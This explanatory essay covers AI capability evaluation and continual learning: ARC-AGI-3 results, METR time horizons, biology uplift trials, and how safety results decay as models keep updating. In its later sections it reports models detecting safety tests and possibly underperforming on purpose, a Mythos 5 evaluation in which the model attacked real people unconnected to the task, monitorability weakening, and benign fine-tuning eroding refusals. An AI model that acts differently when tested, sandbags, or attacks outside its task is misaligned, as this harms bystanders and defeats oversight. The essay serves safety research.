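OpenAI presented Astra as the beginning of an "AGI era". ARC Prize called the model a step change but declined to call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, a definite goal and a narrow format, whereas much real work has none of these. The median human attempt also lasted only 7.4 minutes, so a perfect score shows that a system can learn within a session, but not whether it would be better at a job after three months.

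On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called intenex argued that Astra is effectively an AGI because it has passed the most famous test of progress towards AGI, after the designers had repeatedly made the test harder. The argument has some merit, because a foundation that replaces each test once machines pass it can always say that they have not yet reached AGI. Still, a few dozen short puzzles are a small sample of the skills that people can acquire, and the foundation stated this limitation before it knew the result.

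In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model built explicit symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he has long recommended. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks.

Other benchmarks didn't show the same leap. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 on a broad index of intelligence, the same as Sol, and only two points more on an index of coding. Such indexes mostly measure existing knowledge and skill, so they could easily miss an improvement in learning.

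Practice on similar puzzles may also explain part of the gain. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard colour codes of an earlier ARC test while solving one of its puzzles, although nobody had given it the codes. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. The private games in the new test differ more from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

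Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His revision is more significant than most because he had argued for years that high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of intelligence.

People may still be ahead of AI in games other than these puzzles. In November 2026 Patel still cited how quickly people master new video games as a key difference between them and AI. ARC-AGI-3 results no longer support that claim for small, turn-based puzzles, but commercial games can take dozens of hours and often require quick reactions. The researcher Ege Erdil doesn't expect AI to be able to beat every game on Steam, the online game store, until 2027.

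### How much data a learner needs

Astra came to the games after an enormous amount of training, so its quick learning there doesn't show that it needs little data overall. Language is the easiest place to compare the totals. Suppose, as a rough guess, that a child hears 15,000 words a day. By the age of ten the child has heard

$$15{,}000 \times 365 \times 10 \approx 55 \text{ million words}$$

The figure used earlier to illustrate training compute was a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 7.5 trillion words, nearly 140,000 times as many.

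The comparison is unfair in some ways. The model learns dozens of languages, along with law, medicine and programming, and it would need much less text if it only had to talk like a ten-year-old. The child also gets information that no text contains, by looking at things, handling them and asking questions. Sight can't account for most of the difference, though, because blind children also learn to speak fluently.

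A more serious reply is that the child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and that pre-training is the machine's substitute for evolution. On this view, we should compare only what each learns afterwards. By that comparison, Astra does at least as well as people on ARC-AGI-3.

The size of the genome limits how far this reply can go. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry at most 2 bits:

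$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 0.75 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A model with 200 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 400 gigabytes, over 500 times as much as the human genome, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution therefore can't have given a child anything like the store of facts that a model gets from pre-training. It could have supplied something more compact, such as a tendency to attend to voices, a few assumptions about objects, and above all a good method of learning. But if we mainly inherit a better method, evolution explains why people need less data, and this doesn't show that machines have caught up. Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for, suggests the same thing. In his interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically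 worse than people".

Developers' spending also suggests that machines still need a lot of practice. In December 2025 Patel described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach AI models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this made little sense if a human-like learner was close, because such a learner would pick up these skills on the job.

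Some of the improvement since then has come from better data. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes an experiment with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that combined training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to find out which had done more to improve pre-training. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the gain in data came from filtering out poor text and generating text artificially. This suggests that models improved largely because developers gave them better text, and less because they learned more from the same text. The experiment used public datasets, however, so the leading companies' private methods could give a different answer.

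In April, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* argued that a model reasons well only in subjects its training covered thoroughly, whereas human reasoning isn't bound by subject knowledge. That view may need revising, because Astra's success in wordless, unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with a strict version of it. But the games control only for knowledge, not for practice at reasoning in general, and Astra has had far more of that practice than any person. Chollet's definition counts all prior experience, so by his measure Astra is a less efficient learner than its score suggests.

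### Why new training erases old skills

A bookkeeper who learns a new tax rule doesn't forget how to read a balance sheet. A neural network can do something very like that, and a model with only two weights is enough to show why. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

$$\text{output} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Both weights start at 1, so the model correctly outputs 2 for the inputs (1, 1). We then train it to output 3 for (1, 0). Only $w_1$ affects this output, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. This also changes the model's output for (1, 1) from 2 to 4, which is wrong. Changing $w_2$ to −1 as well would have made both outputs correct, but training didn't do this because it was reducing only the error on the new example.

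Each of a language model's billions of weights contributes to many skills, so training the model on something new can damage what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer notes that they first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and that there is some evidence that larger language models are more prone to it. The brain seems to avoid the problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of cells, while the neocortex changes slowly.

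The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight model, this would push $w_2$ towards −1. It works for large models too, but the developer has to keep suitable old data and pay to train on it again. Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. But because the add-on is small, it is better suited to adjusting a skill than to learning a large new one.

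Google has tried to build models in which some parts learn while others stay stable. Its December 2024 design, Titans, attaches a small memory network to a frozen model, and the memory network changes its own weights in response to surprising input. A later method, Nested Learning, combines fast layers that change immediately with slow layers that hold steady. A test model built with this method, HOPE, outperformed standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated total of around a trillion for the largest commercial models, and Google didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in real use. Ali Behrouz, who led the work, doubted that it would be enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

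Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The algorithm keeps resetting a small share of the network's least useful units so that long training doesn't leave the network unable to learn anything new. That problem is related to forgetting, but a network that can still learn may also forget what it learned before, so Sutton's claim needs a demonstration on a large language model that learns one job after another.

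### What current systems keep

Most products avoid forgetting by leaving the weights unchanged and storing notes, but Astra can also store what it learns as working programs. In another experiment, ARC Prize gave it a place to write and run code while it played. In a maze game, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added others for combat, predicting the movements of patrols, and comparing its predictions with what it saw. A program preserves a lesson more exactly than a note does, and Astra can run it without working out the lesson again. But Astra built a separate set of programs for each game, so the experiment doesn't show whether playing fifty games would make the next one easier.

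Liu's description of human-level learning requires a system to collect its own training data from whatever it encounters, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the lesson without overwriting old ones. Within a single game, Astra does the first two and keeps the result in notes or code. Composer, the Cursor model that retrains on its users' sessions, absorbs lessons into its weights, but people choose the data and define the problem. Neither comes close to a new bookkeeper, who does all three across dozens of different tasks in the first year.

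### Whether continual learning is solved, close or missing

Researchers at Anthropic have been among the most optimistic about continual learning. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that it "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Lambert expected longer inputs to be enough, but wrote in Interconnects that the result might lack the raw intelligence and autonomy that AI leaders associate with superintelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the field was three to five big papers away from a solution.

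With a few weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has partly come true. Astra's results show that a system can retain and use what it learns within a session if the software preserves its reasoning, which supports Lambert's view that much of the problem lies in the software. There is much less evidence that systems can learn over months. GPT-6 still fails Patel's own test. On November 24, Patel said that it "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

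Earlier the same month, Patel had brought his forecast forward. In December 2025 he expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work, according to notes on his talk *What are we scaling?* (2025). Well into 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. His forecast changed because he thinks AI systems will soon automate AI research and that the faster research will supply the abilities they lack, not because he has concluded that models can already learn on the job.

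Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is even better suited to this kind of progress. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company only needs a new training method to work, so it can benefit from a machine that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas. Patel cites Douglas's view that somebody could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before it appeared in 2017.

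He also points to how much research AI systems already do. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, and Anthropic's own report that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work is choosing a good measure of progress, because a system will exploit a bad one. Patel answers that some measures are general enough to be hard to cheat, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters a new video game. He also wants to know how quickly a model trained only on pre-1700 writing could arrive at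 general relativity.

These answers are more convincing for quick learning than for lasting learning. A human or AI researcher can measure text prediction or performance in a new game within hours or days, and try a thousand variations. Finding out whether a system is better at a job after six months takes six months, or a simulation that accurately reproduces that period in less time. Reed's argument that a laboratory can't identify a good learning method without real problems applies especially here. Automated research might therefore improve almost everything else about AI before it produces a machine that learns a job as a new employee does.

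Other forecasters disagree about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert. He expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts that chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel now agrees with Kokotajlo that automated research will come first and lead to human-like learning. If they are right, a developer that waited for a model to learn on the job like a person would get its warning after the acceleration had begun.

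## Whether a threshold can be detected before it is crossed

A capability threshold gives useful warning only if testers can tell that a model is close to it. Nobody can test for a catastrophe directly, so testers choose substitute tasks and infer the real danger from the results. This was easier when models were weak, because a model that failed a simple test could hardly carry out a difficult attack. Models now pass most of the simple tests, and developers increasingly say that they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold.

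### From threat model to verdict

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher. The fear is that such a model would speed up AI development and might also sabotage it. The most direct test would be to give the model a researcher's job for several months, but a company wants an answer before release, so it uses proxy tasks, which are shorter and need some of the same skills. Anthropic's first policy specified tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

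The testers then have to get the model's best effort. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff do this. They connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks until the remaining failures seem to come from the model rather than the set-up. Then they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, about 1,000 runs in total. Reviewers check whether the model ran out of tokens or got its score by cheating. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

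For the human comparison, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the same tasks with the same instructions. They know as little about each project as a new employee would. A "two-hour task" is therefore one a competent newcomer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

The company also needs a margin of safety, because the next model may arrive before the next round of tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin covering a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently predict abilities that far ahead, and that in one area it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely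 to have underestimated its models by much. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush, although a longer interval requires a larger margin.

### What a failed test proves

A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, unless it cheated or had already seen the answer. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. They may also have stopped too early. If a model succeeds at some task in 1% of attempts, the chance that all of six runs fail is

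$$0.99^6 \approx 0.94$$

The testers would probably see no successes at all. But an attacker who tried 500 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

This matters most where a failed attempt wastes little time and success is obvious, as with many software attacks, and less in a laboratory, where each attempt may take weeks.

A passed test can also mislead, because the test is usually easier than the real task it stands in for. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models know enough to pass most of the tests that its staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But answering questions well doesn't show that a model could get a novice through months of laboratory work, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is high either and concludes only that it "cannot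 rule out" a high risk.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, which is the ability to fully automate entry-level research. Under the company's policy, if a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

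When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 with the statement. Whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold then mattered less, because Anthropic had already done much of the work that crossing it would have required.

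This kind of caution is practical when the extra safeguards are little burden, but it does little to persuade anyone else. When Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks later, it said it had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince governments and rival companies to act. Its case was weak because it was unsure whether its own models had reached one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

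One way to resolve the ambiguity is to measure how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

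The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use, and the stock list included some irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

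| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecasters' average prediction for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The difference on the main measure means very little. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success due to the models, because so few people finished.

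The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before they stopped and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. AI probably helped a little, and an enormous benefit is unlikely.

The trial also gives some idea of how far written tests overstate the help that models give. In the planning exercise described earlier, volunteers with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as volunteers with only the internet. In the laboratory trial, which included Opus 4 among its models, the estimated benefit was a factor of 1.4. The exercises measured different things, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a smaller benefit in the laboratory would be expected because manual skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial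 rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

These results do not set an upper limit for newer models. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models may not make these errors of knowledge and reasoning, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology tools that already make fewer of them. More practised users might also have done better, since the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also left out setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, so even the participants who finished had not shown that they could do the whole job alone.

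The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, when Opus 4.6 was already out. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial that had the same problem, and says these studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Such trials are still worth running because they show how much to discount a quick test, but they can't serve as the check on each new release.

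### Task length as a measure of ability

For automated research, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes an expert. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to 3 hours.

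The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, since models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. It also hides a lot of variation among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

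*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's researchers estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve.

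By that point METR was running out of suitable tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Many of the human times for long tasks were also guesses rather than measurements. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

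Limited measurement is a problem for any threshold defined by task length. The critics of OpenAI's red line proposed a halt once models succeed half the time at two-month tasks. That is roughly 320 working hours, about twenty times the longest task length METR could then measure reliably.

Cotra doubts that the idea makes sense for tasks that long. A year-long software project can be divided in a way that fixing a small bug can't, because whoever fixes the bug has to keep the whole problem in mind. The project may be only "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, models that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to run projects of any size by handing pieces to one another. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a project benefit from understanding things that nobody writes down.

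The time-horizon scale is also uneven for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so steady doubling on METR's chart may not mean steady progress.

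A more basic objection, which METR itself acknowledges, is that its tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons that people infer from benchmark scores with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure these inferred horizons, so the criticism applies mainly to people who extrapolate from its chart. Even so, a model could pass a threshold set in benchmark hours long before it could do a researcher's job.

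METR has responded by changing the test. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Progress was still exponential on some abilities, but the models did worse on tasks that couldn't be scored automatically. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. This is better evidence about research ability than another long coding task would be, though it depends on the opinions of METR's staff.

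### What experts find when they try

In red-teaming, experts try to make a system do a harmful task, or the closest safe version of it. This works best in cybersecurity, where a tester can attack real software on an isolated machine.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows what a benchmark can miss. OpenAI had earlier said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

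Experts then tested the model on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. This was one of the few cases in which a developer moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer, because the test was nearly the same as the dangerous activity itself.

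Biologists can't do the equivalent, so they use stand-in tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which 32 people used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Of these, 27 said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders thought that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 made the work about seven and a half times faster.

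No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. Anthropic classified the model as below the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but he objects that nobody has said what score would have put it above. Without that figure, the company collects numbers that rise a little with each model and then decides by intuition. He isn't convinced that this method would reveal a sudden change in advance.

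The feasibility scores are more informative than the participants' own estimates because the graders looked at the finished work. The scores suggest the model saved experts time on a task they still couldn't do well.

### When the tests run out

Outside testers have the same shortage of hard problems. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but couldn't establish a limit. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes, such as choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended research task, and partly on information from Anthropic that the model was a normal step forward, both of which are weaker evidence than a test the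 model fails.

Such reasoning from trends assumes that progress is smooth. In 2024 Anthropic gave the same reason for not worrying much about its rough safety margin, and said that it might need proper numerical predictions later. Even smooth progress can use up a margin quickly. In 2025 horizons were doubling about every 135 days, according to Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Between two tests six months apart, the horizon would then grow by a factor of

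$$2^{182/135} \approx 2.5$$

Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon 2.4 times as long, although both horizon estimates are very uncertain. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 was larger, at eightfold. If an ability that a threshold tracks rose as sharply, one release could be well below the threshold and the next well above it. Testing during training would help, but only if the tests were hard enough to detect the change.

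### Models that recognise a test

Many tests measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and these tests rely on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from a simulated tool can reveal the test.

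The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, has found the same thing. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment. A model can consider this possibility without being sure of it or acting on it, so in its own behavioural tests Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity and had a judge score the results. The judge decided that awareness of the test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

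In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the system card gives little or no indication of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changed the model's choices. If the model mostly behaves better when it suspects a test, the results are too optimistic, and readers can't correct for this without an estimate of the effect.

Awareness of being tested distorts tests of ability less, because a model can't find a software flaw just by guessing that it is in a test. But a model could deliberately underperform, which would make a failed test even weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

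A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise counting harmful behaviour in a test as evidence against a model even if its reasoning shows that it thought nothing was real.

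AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that access made the incident possible. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On October 1, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its work, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run. Testers have to choose between a sealed environment that a model may recognise as a test and a realistic one from which it may do harm.

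Developers can partly make up for weak tests by watching how models behave in use. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. But monitoring is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that let a monitor catch an agent misbehaving, and reports that many are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

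### Earlier triggers, outside evaluators and forecasts

If testers can't tell exactly when a model reaches a dangerous level, a company can act at a lower one, where a mistake is less serious because the model is less dangerous. OpenAI has used its cyber levels in roughly this way. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and strengthened its safeguards with each later release, so it had about seven months of practice before it declared Astra Critical. Anthropic's lower level for AI research was less useful, because the company dropped it just as it became difficult to rule out that a model had reached it. Testers can have the same trouble telling whether a model has reached a lower level, so setting one helps only if the company acts before it is certain.

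Outside evaluators can check a company's judgement, but their conclusions depend on the information they get. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Under a similar arrangement for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found that the model was a "substantial step" beyond Fable 5.1, the previous public model, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research.

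METR tells readers to rely instead on its later assessment from inside Anthropic. Close access produced a much more useful answer than a short test of a finished model. The public can't check most of the evidence, but METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

A company could use forecasts to decide when to start preparing, but their record is mixed. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check.

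Greenblatt had seen the opposite in August 2025, when GPT-5 managed little more than two hours. He had thought there were fairly good arguments that models might reach eight by then. The error was larger in the laboratory trial, where experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, and 5% did. Most of that error came from expecting AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, when in the trial it added none. The rest came from overestimating how many people would succeed without AI. A company that had timed its tests by these forecasts would have tested too late for software in 2026 and too early for biology in 2025.

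## Whether test results still hold when a model keeps learning

The tests described so far examine one version of a model, but a model that keeps learning during use changes with its first update. It may gain an ability it lacked when it was tested, or become more likely to use one it already had.

Stephanie Chan (2026) argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that most current safety methods assume a fixed model. Test results from before release may no longer hold once the model starts to change. Repeating all the tests continually would cost too much, and so would repeating the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. That safety training currently comes near the end, after the model has done most of its learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a "last-mover advantage", which developers lose if the model keeps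 learning from its users.

Test results can stop holding even if a model's weights stay the same. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that a system with stored notes already behaves differently for different users and at different times. They also note that training can have unpredictable side effects. For example, when one developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, the model began to mention goblins more often.

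### A month of daily updates

Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months it changes in two worrying ways, although nobody attacks it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, so it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users, most with an honest purpose, object when it refuses a request, so it learns to give way.

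Some invented numbers show how this could go over a month. Suppose CodeBot solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks at release, and its developer requires stronger safeguards at 50%. Each night's update adds half a percentage point, so CodeBot reaches the threshold after

$$\frac{50 - 40}{0.5} = 20 \text{ days}$$

Each update also makes it refuse 0.2 points fewer harmful requests.

| Day | Hacking tasks solved | Harmful requests refused |
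|---|---|---|
| 0 (release) | 40% | 98% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 45% | 96% |
| 20 | 50% | 94% |
| 30 | 55% | 92% |

The model in use matches the one tested at release for only one day. The ten-point margin lasts until day 20, but the developer can't learn that from the release test, which measures the model's ability and not how fast it is changing. If the model gained two points a night, the margin would last five days. By day 30 CodeBot complies with four times as many harmful requests as it did at release, although no single update raised the number much. A developer that compared each version only with the previous night's might never notice the increase.

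Now suppose 500 companies each have their own copy, which updates every night. After 30 nights there have been 15,000 versions, and the 500 in use all differ. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has a separate model that updates every minute, which makes 720,000 versions a day. METR needs at least a week or two to measure one model's time horizon, so inspectors would have to test a sample, which can easily miss a rare problem. If five of the 500 copies had become dangerous and inspectors tested 20 at random, they would miss all five about 81% of the time.

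If the developer merges the copies' lessons every night, there is only one version to test, but a bad lesson from one customer can reach all the others by morning.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

The best evidence that safe behaviour can weaken comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately fine-tuned small open models. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 3,000 examples from a harmless collection of instructions and answers, then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. When the examples were chosen at random, the rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for a Qwen model and from 3.2% to 9.8% for a Llama model.

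Bach and colleagues calculated how much each example would change the model's weights. Training on the fifth of examples with the largest calculated changes raised the rates to 18.4% and 15.1%, while training on examples near the middle raised them only to 5.8% and 4.9%. Many of the damaging examples required very short answers, and the models had to change a lot to produce them because they normally wrote long ones. The content was harmless, but learning the format seems to have undone some of the safety training.

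This suggests leaving out the examples that push hardest. Bach and colleagues tested this on a third model that learned four tasks in a row. After ordinary training, the model gave in to 16.6% of harmful requests, compared with 6.0% when they selected the examples. Choosing the examples with the weakest push protected safety even better, but lowered performance on the tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Neither approach stopped the erosion completely. Even with the middling examples, the Qwen model gave in more than twice as often as before, and four tasks are far fewer than a system would learn in a year of work.

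Further training can also change behaviour other than refusals. *VISA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on factual material sharply changed its scores on a scale of social values. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no pre-release test of a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after an update. They demonstrated this on models they had built to be fragile, which doesn't show that ordinary models are as fragile.

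### Measuring drift from outside

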